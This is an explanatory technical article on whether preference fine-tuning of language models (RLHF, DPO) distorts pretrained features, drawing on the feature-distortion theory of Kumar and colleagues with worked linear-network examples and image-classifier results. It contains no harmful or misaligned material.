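# Whether Preference Fine-Tuning Distorts a Language Model's Pretrained Representations

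## Pretrained representations and how preference training changes a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first pretrain it on trillions of words, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it on far less data to shape how it answers. In preference fine-tuning, which is part of this later training, a person or a model standing in for one picks the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. This usually makes the assistant more helpful, but it can also lower its scores on tasks it used to do well. One possible explanation comes from work on image classifiers, where further training of a whole network can change its internal features unevenly and make them less useful for unfamiliar inputs. Judging whether this explanation applies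 to language models requires knowing what their features are and how preference training changes them.

### From a token to a probability

A language model given the text "The capital of France is" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vocabulary of Apertus 1.0, an open Swiss model, has 131,072 entries. Each entry, including the one for the last word, "is", has its own row in an embedding matrix, and that row is a vector, or list of numbers.

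That vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions to the vector. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, which is how "France" affects the vector at "is". A feed-forward network then adds the result of a nonlinear calculation on that position alone. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and its vector has 4,096 numbers throughout. Attention cannot use later tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole text.

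The vector at a given layer is the hidden state. "Representation" and "features" are two more names for it: the activations that the network computes for an input at some layer. (Ferrando and colleagues reserve "features" for properties of the input that a human could name. The literature on feature distortion means the vector itself.)

The last component is the head, a matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry. A token's score is the dot product of its column with the final hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "Paris" scores 9 and "Lyon" scores 6, then "Paris" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "Lyon". The model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the head is linear, it can only compute weighted sums of the features the layers have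 already produced, and a head that works well with one set of features may work badly with another.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts all of a model's weights to make the actual next token in a huge corpus more probable. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material for "midtraining", then 50 or 100 billion tokens that mix long documents with midtraining data. The midtraining mix already includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even the "base" model has been trained on some of the format that later stages teach.

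A base model continues text, so it might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but computes it only on the response tokens. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

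Preference training usually follows. Suppose someone writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One response tells them to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. (Both responses are Lambert's, slightly shortened.) They give nearly the same advice but differ in tone. A labeler who picks the gentler one produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

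Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made this recipe standard, by having about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Newer preference datasets often involve no human comparison. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's dataset includes 125,000 pairs in which the chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. These pairs are labelled on the presumption that the larger model wrote the better response.

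The order of training stages varies between models. Olmo 3 ends with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, while Apertus 1.5 puts that stage before preference training. A capability test on a finished model therefore measures the combined effects of several stages, and only checkpoints from between the stages can separate them.

Preference training is also short compared with pretraining, and it uses a lower learning rate, or step size. Of the roughly 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 47 went to pretraining and its extensions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining. *WildTrace* (2026), which repeats that model's later training stages on the public data, uses 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for preference training, a three-hundredth of the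 pretraining peak. This gives some reason to expect small changes to the weights, though they can still add up to a large change in behavior.

Lambert says that most of a final model's potential comes from the base model and that later training draws it out. He expects this to hold mainly for lighter post-training recipes, now that some developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning. To the extent that he is right, preference training depends on features the model learned in pretraining.

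### What preference training optimizes

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with a reward model. Developers take a language model, usually the one that SFT produced, remove its head and put in its place a small linear layer that turns the final hidden state into a single number. Write *x* for a prompt, *y_w* for the chosen response ("w" for winner), *y_l* for the rejected one and *r_φ(x, y)* for the number that the reward model, with weights *φ*, gives to response *y*. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the loss is

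$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *E* is an average over the dataset *D* of pairs, and *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 points to every score would therefore not change the probabilities or the loss. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are tied, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

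The reward model then supplies the target for the language model proper, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. Write *π_θ(y | x)* for the probability that the policy, with weights *θ*, gives to response *y*, and *π_ref* for the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

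The average is now over prompts from the dataset and responses that the policy itself writes. *D_KL* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*π_θ*/*π_ref*) over those responses. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient *β* controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in the responses, not as a way to protect capabilities as such.

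Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best policy for a given reward *r* is the reference model reweighted by *exp(r/β)* and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives *s_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ/π_ref)*, where both models' probabilities are those of response *y* to prompt *x*, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since only differences between scores matter, that term cancels when one substitutes the expression into the pairwise loss:

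$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Every symbol is as before. There is no new head: the error signal passes back through the pretrained one into the layers below.

This loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. If *β* is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the loss is 0.31. The loss is also 0.31 if the chosen response falls by 5 and the rejected one by 15, in which case the lost probability has gone to some other response that nobody compared. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, observed this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model, where the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of rejected ones by 26.35. They trained for five or six passes over the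 data, whereas *WildTrace* makes one, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

Many variants exist, and Lambert thinks that the choice among DPO's descendants matters far less than the starting model and the data. Five names recur:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization), the classic algorithm for the RLHF objective, limits how far each update can shift a token's probability and uses an extra network to predict the reward to come.
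- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the extra network and compares each response with others to the same prompt.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs no pairs, only single responses with a label of good or bad.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) drops the reference model and adds to the SFT loss a term that lowers the odds of the rejected response relative to the chosen one.
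- SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference model, and uses the average log-probability per token in place of the total.

PPO and GRPO train on responses generated by the current policy, which are called on-policy data. The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which may come from other models.

### Three things "distortion" can mean

Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, almost always changes the features. Whether this does harm depends on the kind of change, and a toy example with two-dimensional features is enough to distinguish the kinds.

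Suppose a model has to sort reviews into positive and negative. It is fine-tuned on film reviews, so film reviews are in-distribution and restaurant reviews are out-of-distribution (OOD). A positive film review has the features (1, 0), and a positive restaurant review has (1, 1). The negative reviews have (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), respectively. The head (1, 0) scores every positive review 1 and every negative review −1. The table shows three ways training might change the model, each with a head that fits the film reviews.

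| Change to the features | Positive film review | Positive restaurant review | Head that fits films | Film score | Restaurant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| All turn by 90° | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Only films turn by 90° | (0, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Restaurant reviews collapse | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

When all the features rotate together by 90°, the geometry changes, and the old head (1, 0) now gives film reviews a score of 0. No information is lost, though, because rotating the head by the same 90° restores every score exactly. Ferrando and colleagues make the general point that in linear networks, the next matrix can undo any rotation and leave the output unchanged. Inside a feed-forward network, the nonlinearity breaks this symmetry, so the next matrix generally can't undo a rotation there. Still,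 a large difference between raw activations before and after training does not by itself show damage.

When only the features of the film reviews turn, the head that fits them gets every restaurant review wrong. The classifier theory calls this feature distortion. The features of inputs like the training data move more than those of other inputs, so a head fitted to the first group no longer suits the second. The information also survives in this case, since the head (2, −1) would restore all the original scores, but training on film reviews alone does not steer the model toward that head.

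Only the collapse destroys information, because positive and negative restaurant reviews end up with the same representation and no head can separate them. Researchers usually test for such a loss with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's frozen features. If the probe succeeds where the model's own head fails, the information is still there. A failed probe is less conclusive, since the information may be gone or may remain in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover.

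The KL penalty in RLHF does not directly prevent this distortion. It compares output probabilities, so the features and the output head can rotate together without increasing the penalty. It also applies only to prompts from the training set, which correspond to the film reviews in this example.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, in the sense relevant to features, is the capability a model loses through alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues used the term when RLHF left their models worse than GPT-3, the base model, on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. Some people use the term more broadly to include money, developer time and extra compute, as in *Alignment Tax*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI.

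Researchers use "forgetting" for any case where a model fails at something it got right before training, whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to elicit. A model that has learned to give short answers or to refuse more often may score lower even though its features are intact.

The question is whether preference training damages the features it relies on and, if so, whether that damage is why capabilities fall. Even if training does damage them, the damage may not be the cause, because the features could deteriorate in ways that no test detects while the scores fall for some other reason.

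## Why full fine-tuning can distort good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the main argument that full fine-tuning can damage good features. In its experiments, training every weight of an image classifier usually worked better on familiar images than training a new head on frozen features, but worse on very different images. The paper also proves that the same tradeoff appears in a two-layer linear network. The proof uses two facts about gradient descent in that network. Training never changes the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data, and it can't change the size of the head without also changing the features of other inputs.

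### A network with two layers

An input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. A matrix *B* with *k* rows turns it into *k* features, *Bx*, and a head *v*, a list of *k* numbers, combines the features into a single output, *v·Bx*. One such network, with weights *B⋆* and *v⋆*, gives the correct output for every input. The output depends only on the product of the two layers, so the correct output is *w⋆·x*, where *w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆*.

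Pretraining produces a matrix *B₀* but no head for the new task, so the head *v* starts at zero or at random values. The pretrained features are "good" if *B₀* is close to *B⋆* after the best possible rotation, since a head can undo a rotation.

The training inputs are the rows of a matrix *X*, and *Y* holds their correct outputs. These inputs span an *m*-dimensional subspace *S*, which is only part of the input space. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 10,000 input dimensions, a 5,000-dimensional *S*, and 100 features. Out-of-distribution inputs can also have components outside *S*.

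Linear probing keeps *B* at *B₀* and trains only *v*. Full fine-tuning trains both to reduce the squared error. If *r = XBᵀv − Y* is the list of errors on the training inputs, the loss and its gradients are

$$\hat L(v,B)=\|r\|^2,\qquad \nabla_B \hat L = 2\,v\,r^\top X,\qquad \nabla_v \hat L = 2\,B X^\top r$$

Now take an input *u* that is orthogonal to every training input, so that *Xu = 0*. Its features are *Bu*, and a gradient step changes them in proportion to

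$$(\nabla_B \hat L)\,u = 2\,v\,r^\top (Xu) = 0$$

The features of *u* therefore keep their pretrained values throughout training, while the features of inputs inside *S* generally change as long as some error remains and the head is not zero. This uneven change is a clear case of feature distortion. The output for *u* still changes, even though its features do not, because all inputs share the head.

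### A worked example

Suppose the correct output is *x₁ + x₂*. The model has one feature, with pretrained weights *B₀ = (1, 1)*, which already computes this sum, so the right head is *v = 1*. The only training input is (1, 0), with the correct output 1.

Linear probing fits *v* so that *v* × 1 equals 1. The solution, *v* = 1, is correct for every input, including (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

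Full fine-tuning can also change *B = (b₁, b₂)*. The weight *b₂* never moves, because the training input has a zero in that position. The other two weights follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2\,b_1(vb_1-1),\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2\,v\,(vb_1-1)$$

These equations describe gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Multiplying the left equation by *v* and the right one by *b₁* gives the same expression, so *v²* and *b₁²* change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. If *v* starts at 0 and *b₁* at 1, then *v² − b₁² = −1* throughout training. Training ends when *vb₁ = 1*. Substituting *b₁ = 1/v* gives *v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0*, so *v ≈ 0.786* and *b₁ ≈ 1.272*.

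The model now fits the training point exactly, but its output at (0, 1) is 0.786 instead of 1. Both layers grew to fit the training point, so the head stopped short of the value that the unchanged weight *b₂* needs. Other starting values for the head give other results:

| Head at the start | Head at the end | *b₁* at the end | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 0.786 |
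| 1 (the probed head) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.817 | 0.550 | 1 | 1.817 |
| −2 | −1.817 | −0.550 | 1 | −1.817 |

All four runs reach zero training loss, so they fit the training data equally well. In the last run, the head *v* can't cross zero because *v²* always exceeds *b₁²* by 3. The feature changes sign instead, which leaves the output at (0, 1) with the wrong sign. Only the run with the probed head gives the right answer everywhere. Its error is already zero at the start, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights.

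### The general argument

The constant difference is not peculiar to this example. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow conserves a matrix version of it for any two neighboring layers with no nonlinearity between them. In the present notation,

$$v(t)\,v(t)^\top - B(t)\,B(t)^\top = v_0v_0^\top - B_0B_0^\top$$

To check it, differentiate both products on the left. Each has the derivative *−2(BXᵀrvᵀ + vrᵀXBᵀ)*, so they cancel.

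Kumar and colleagues use this law to show that a fine-tuned network can almost never be correct on every input. In the simplest case, the pretrained features are perfect, so *B₀ = B⋆*. Suppose that at some time *t* the network gives the correct output for every input. Inputs orthogonal to the data still have their pretrained features. If those inputs can produce every possible list of *k* features, then *v⋆* is the only head that is correct for all of them, so *v(t) = v⋆*.

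The network's overall weights must also equal *w⋆*, which means that *B(t)ᵀv⋆ = B₀ᵀv⋆*. Now multiply the conserved matrix by *v⋆* on both sides:

$$(v_0\cdot v_\star)^2 - \|B_0^\top v_\star\|^2 = (v(t)\cdot v_\star)^2 - \|B(t)^\top v_\star\|^2$$

The two terms with *B* are equal and cancel. Since *v(t) = v⋆*, this leaves *(v₀·v⋆)² = (v⋆·v⋆)²*, which is a condition on the head *before* training. A zero head fails it, and a random head almost surely does too. A network that starts with such a head must therefore make errors either on inputs orthogonal to the data, because the head is wrong, or on inputs within the span of the data, because the features have moved too far.

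The full proof follows the same steps with "approximately equal" in place of "equal", which yields a lower bound on the error. This is Theorem 3.3. For every time *t*,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(C\,\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}\;-\;\epsilon\right)$$

where *L_ood* is the average squared error on out-of-distribution inputs. *C* is a fixed positive constant that appears in the proof but not in the main statement. The other terms are as follows.

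- *φ* is the head alignment error, defined by *φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|*. It measures how badly the starting head fails the condition above. Because of the squares it is also zero for *v₀ = −v⋆*, so the bound is uninformative about a head that points in exactly the wrong direction.
- *cos θ_max(R₀, S^⊥)* compares *R₀*, the space spanned by the rows of *B₀*, with *S^⊥*, the directions orthogonal to the data. Take the unit vector in *R₀* that the training data cover best. The cosine is the length of its remaining part outside *S*. If the data cover some direction in *R₀* completely, the cosine is zero and the argument fails, because inputs outside the data no longer determine the whole head.
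- *ε* is an upper limit on the distance between *B₀* and *B⋆*. It counts against the bound because errors from pretraining and from fine-tuning could in principle cancel, though Kumar and colleagues think this very unlikely.
- *Σ* is the average of *xxᵀ* over out-of-distribution inputs, and *σ_min(Σ)* is its smallest eigenvalue. It is large when those inputs vary substantially in every direction, including the directions where the model is wrong.

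The bound is loose. In the worked example, if *B₀* is rescaled to length 1 as the theorem requires and the head starts at zero, the error at (0, 1) is 0.38, while the formula gives 0.24 times *C* when *Σ* is the identity matrix. (The theorem assumes *m* < *d − k* and the example has *m = d − k*, but the proof also works with equality.) With 10,000 input dimensions, training data that span a random 5,000-dimensional subspace, and 100 features, the cosine is roughly 0.6. For perfect features, a zero head and a *w⋆* of length 1, the bound is then about 0.015 times *C*. A model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1 on the same scale. So the theorem proves that fine-tuning does some damage, but for a network of realistic size the damage it guarantees is very small.

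It also guarantees errors only in some directions outside the data. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that there are errors in every such direction.

### Why stopping early does not help

Stopping training before the features have moved far can't fully solve the problem, because the theorem's bound applies at every moment of training. The conserved quantity restricts the whole path of the weights, and the correct network isn't on that path. In the example, the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.786, so stopping sooner would leave the output at (0, 1) further from 1.

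Early stopping does help with noisy training labels. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies this in a model where only a few inputs matter. Given enough data and a strong enough signal, fine-tuning finds the relevant inputs that pretraining missed before it starts to use any new irrelevant ones, so stopping at the right time avoids fitting the noise. The error in Theorem 3.3 doesn't come from noise, since the frozen directions and the conservation law don't depend on the labels.

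### When probing wins and when fine-tuning wins

A lower bound on the error of fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that probing is better. Kumar and colleagues therefore also prove an upper bound for probing, whose out-of-distribution error shrinks to zero as the pretrained features approach perfection. The fine-tuned network's error does not. Theorem 3.5 combines the two results:

$$\frac{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{probing})}{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{fine-tuning at any time } t)} \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } B_0 \to B_\star$$

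The convergence is in probability because the data and the starting head are random. The theorem requires the data to overlap at least partly with every direction the features use, so that probing can find the right head. The data need not cover any of these directions completely. For normally distributed inputs, another version of the theorem gives an explicit threshold for the feature error, below which probing outperforms full fine-tuning with high probability.

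On in-distribution data, however, fine-tuning almost surely has lower error than probing if no head on the pretrained features reproduces *w⋆* exactly and fine-tuning converges to a local minimum (Proposition 3.6). Every local minimum of a two-layer linear network is also a global one, so fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly, and therefore also fits every input in their span. Probing generally can't fit the training data perfectly, because it adjusts only *k* parameters and the data have more than *k* dimensions.

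A slightly larger example has both effects. Let the correct output be *x₁ + x₂ + x₃*, and train on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The model again has one feature, with *B₀ = (1, b, 1)*, so the pretrained feature is perfect when *b = 1* and gets worse as *b* moves away from 1. Every correct output in the table is 1.

| *b* | Probing, at (0, 1, 0) | Probing, at (0, 0, 1) | Full fine-tuning from *v* = 0, at (0, 0, 1) | LP-FT, at (0, 0, 1) |
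|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.23 |

Full fine-tuning and LP-FT, which starts fine-tuning from the probed head, both fit the two training points exactly. With *b = 0.9*, full fine-tuning does better than probing on the training points but worse on the unfamiliar input (0, 0, 1), as the theory predicts. With *b = 0.5*, it does better on both. Probing and full fine-tuning are about equally far off on the unfamiliar input when *b* is 0.8. The theory's warning therefore applies only to a model whose pretrained features are already close to what the new task needs.

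### Starting from a probed head

Since the damage depends on the starting head, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head by probing before fine-tuning, instead of starting from a random one. Proposition 3.7 supports this for perfect features. Probing then finds the exact solution, so *r = 0*, both gradients vanish, and fine-tuning changes nothing. The out-of-distribution error stays at zero, whereas fine-tuning from a normally distributed random head gives a positive error at every time *t*.

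Kumar and colleagues call this limited result "just a first cut". When the features are perfect, probing alone solves the problem, so LP-FT is only worth using when the features are somewhat wrong. Nobody has proved an upper bound on its error in that case. A bound is hard to prove because there is no general formula for the path of the weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for linear networks, but only from special starting points where the conserved matrix is a multiple of the identity. A probed head on two or more orthonormal features doesn't meet that condition unless the head is zero.

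The table shows why a general guarantee may be hard to get. With *b = 0.5*, LP-FT does worst of the three methods on the unfamiliar input. Because the feature's second weight is small, probing compensates by making the head too large, and fine-tuning starts from that head. Full fine-tuning from zero tends to leave the head too small, which here offsets part of the error. With *b = 1.5*, the offset disappears and LP-FT is the closest of the three, at 0.78.

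In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) found a similar problem in a nonlinear network. Their model has learned every feature it needs except one. Probing gives the existing features the wrong output weights, because the weights have to make up for the missing feature. Once fine-tuning begins to learn that feature, the output weights must change again, and the existing features change with them. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well at first but then deteriorated, and by the end it had distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning. They measured distortion by fitting a new head for the old task, so refitting the head would not remove it.

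In their analysis, the better remedy is to train the head much faster than the features. They prove that, in the limit of an infinitely faster head and a very small starting weight for the new feature, the network learns the new feature while the old ones stay in place. The one-feature example behaves the same way. If the head's learning rate is ten times that of *b₁*, the conserved quantity becomes *v² − 10b₁²*, and the output at (0, 1) is 0.957 instead of 0.786. Penalizing changes to the hidden weights also worked well in the simulation. However, on the one image dataset where Kumar and colleagues tried a faster head and a similar penalty, LP-FT did better than either. The choice of remedy therefore seems to depend on whether the task needs features that pretraining did not provide.

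Other work gives a reason to expect a probed head to help outside linear networks. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, analyzed classifiers with an approximation based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which assumes that training moves the weights only slightly. Under it, the change in the features of an input *x* is

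$$\phi(x)-\phi_0(x) = \eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i$$

Here *η* is the learning rate, *V₀* is the starting head, and *δᵢ* is the difference between the correct label of training example *xᵢ* and the predicted probabilities. *Θ(x, xᵢ)* measures how much a weight change that alters the features of *xᵢ* also alters those of *x*. In a linear network, *Θ* is zero when *x* is orthogonal to the training data, which recovers the result of Kumar and colleagues. In a deep network, *Θ* usually isn't zero, so the features of unfamiliar inputs change too, and distortion varies in degree.

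A probed head makes *δᵢ* smaller, so the features change less. Tomihari and Sato add that probing produces a larger head. The change in the features is proportional to the head's size, but the resulting change in the output grows with the square of that size, so a larger head can produce the same change in output with a smaller change in features. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* that the loss and accuracy at the start of fine-tuning largely determine how far the features move.

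### What the theorem assumes

Several assumptions limit how far these results carry over to other networks.

- **Linearity.** The features of unfamiliar inputs stay exactly fixed only because *B* acts directly on the input. In a deep network, later layers receive vectors that training has already changed. The coupling between layers is more robust, since Du and colleagues prove a weaker conservation law for networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero.
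- **Infinitely small steps.** With ordinary gradient descent the conservation law is only approximate. Weight decay and adaptive optimizers such as Adam generally break it.
- **A single output and squared error.** The conservation law holds for any differentiable loss, but the bound is for squared error. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, note that most theories of this kind cover either single-output linear networks or the NTK approximation. In the model they study instead, the relative size of the layers before pretraining also affects whether fine-tuning can reuse old features and still refine them.
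- **Shared, good features.** The same features must suit familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and pretraining must have come close to finding them.
- **Missing directions.** The training data must leave at least *k* input dimensions uncovered, and the unfamiliar inputs must use them.
- **A badly aligned head.** If *φ* is zero, the theorem gives no positive lower bound. Image classifiers usually get a new head for each task, and so does a reward model, but DPO starts from the head that the language model already has.

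## What experiments on classifiers confirmed and where the effect disappears

Deep image classifiers violate most of the theorem's assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions on real networks. As predicted, full fine-tuning performed worse than probing on most unfamiliar images. But their evidence that feature distortion caused the difference is weaker, and later experiments reversed some of the results.

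### Ten distribution shifts

Each test pairs a training set with OOD images from the same categories. In Living-17, a network learns to recognize 17 kinds of animal. The training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the OOD images show brown bears and polar bears. In DomainNet, the network trains on sketches and is tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. In FMoW, it trains on satellite images of North America and is tested on satellite images of Africa and Europe. Four of the ten tests use the same training set, ImageNet, which has over a million labelled images.

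The pretrained networks came from two families. MoCo learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP learns to match images with their captions. The ImageNet tests used a CLIP vision transformer called ViT-B/16, and the other tests used ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

For full fine-tuning, Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates per dataset and chose the rate and the stopping point by accuracy on held-out in-distribution images. The probe was a logistic regression on the last features before the head. They ran each setting three times and used the out-of-distribution images only for the final evaluation. On ImageNet, which takes more compute to train on, they tried three learning rates and ran each setting once.

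| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

These averages fit the theory well, but probing's lead varies enormously between test sets.

| OOD test set | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | Probing | Probing's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | CLIP | 55.5 | 79.7 | 24.2 |
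| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | CLIP | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | CLIP | 27.8 | 45.7 | 17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP | 40.5 | 46.4 | 5.9 |
| FMoW | MoCo | 32.0 | 36.6 | 4.6 |
| Living-17 | MoCo | 77.8 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| STL (after training on CIFAR-10) | MoCo | 82.4 | 85.1 | 2.7 |
| Entity-30 | MoCo | 60.7 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | CLIP | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
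| CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

Most of probing's average lead comes from the top three rows. On the other seven test sets, it leads by an average of only 1.2 points. DomainNet has the largest gap but is a poor example of the predicted tradeoff, because full fine-tuning also did worse on in-distribution images (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small.

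The results for LP-FT are more consistent, since it matched or beat full fine-tuning on every OOD test set. Higher in-distribution accuracy alone does not explain the gain, because at checkpoints where both methods scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

### How far the features moved

The theory also says that fine-tuning does worse because it moves the features of in-distribution images more than those of OOD images. To check this, Kumar and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance each image's features moved during training. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved in-distribution features by 0.0188 on average and OOD features by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction and far larger than the margin of error, 0.0001.

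The difference is still small. In the linear theory, features orthogonal to the training data do not move, whereas here the OOD features moved 89% as far as the others. The gap is wider on DomainNet, where the OOD features moved 1.60 and the others 2.08. On FMoW, the OOD features moved farther than the others (0.0562 against 0.0487), even though probing did better there.

A gap of 11% seems too small to explain much by itself, but an average distance doesn't measure direction. If the two groups move equally far in different directions, the averages show no gap, yet a head that fits one group will fail on the other. A more direct test would fit a new head to the fine-tuned features using labelled OOD images and check whether the lost accuracy returns.

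LP-FT provides better evidence because it changes how far the features move instead of only measuring it. On Living-17, it moved in-distribution features by 0.0011 and OOD features by 0.0009, less than a fifteenth as far as full fine-tuning, and OOD accuracy rose from about 78% to 82.6%. Three other ways of limiting feature movement raised it to between 80% and 81%: giving the head ten times the learning rate, penalizing changes to the other weights, and freezing the network while training an equally large one beside it. Large feature movement therefore seems to hurt OOD accuracy on Living-17. But these methods limit movement in both groups of features, so the results do not show that *uneven* movement is the problem.

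Kumar and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had simply gone on too long. They chose the settings for both methods by OOD accuracy, which practitioners usually can't do. Full fine-tuning still trailed, averaging 61.3% against 67.1%. This agrees with the theorem, whose bound holds at every moment of training. But the gap on STL shrank to 0.6 points, and on FMoW full fine-tuning moved ahead.

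### Where full fine-tuning wins

Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators closely followed the procedures used to build CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is consistent with the theory, because such images contain little that is absent from the training data.

Full fine-tuning also had higher OOD accuracy than probing when the pretrained features were worse. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with an older MoCo network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Probing's OOD accuracy dropped from 82% to 66%, while full fine-tuning's dropped only from 78% to 71%. The theory predicts this reversal, but so would almost any other account, because fine-tuning can repair poor features while probing leaves them unchanged.

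Feature quality also depends on the layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) fitted probes at every depth of a vision transformer and found that those on the final layers did worse the more the new data differed from the pretraining data. So a probe on the final layer can fail even if earlier layers contain the information the task needs.

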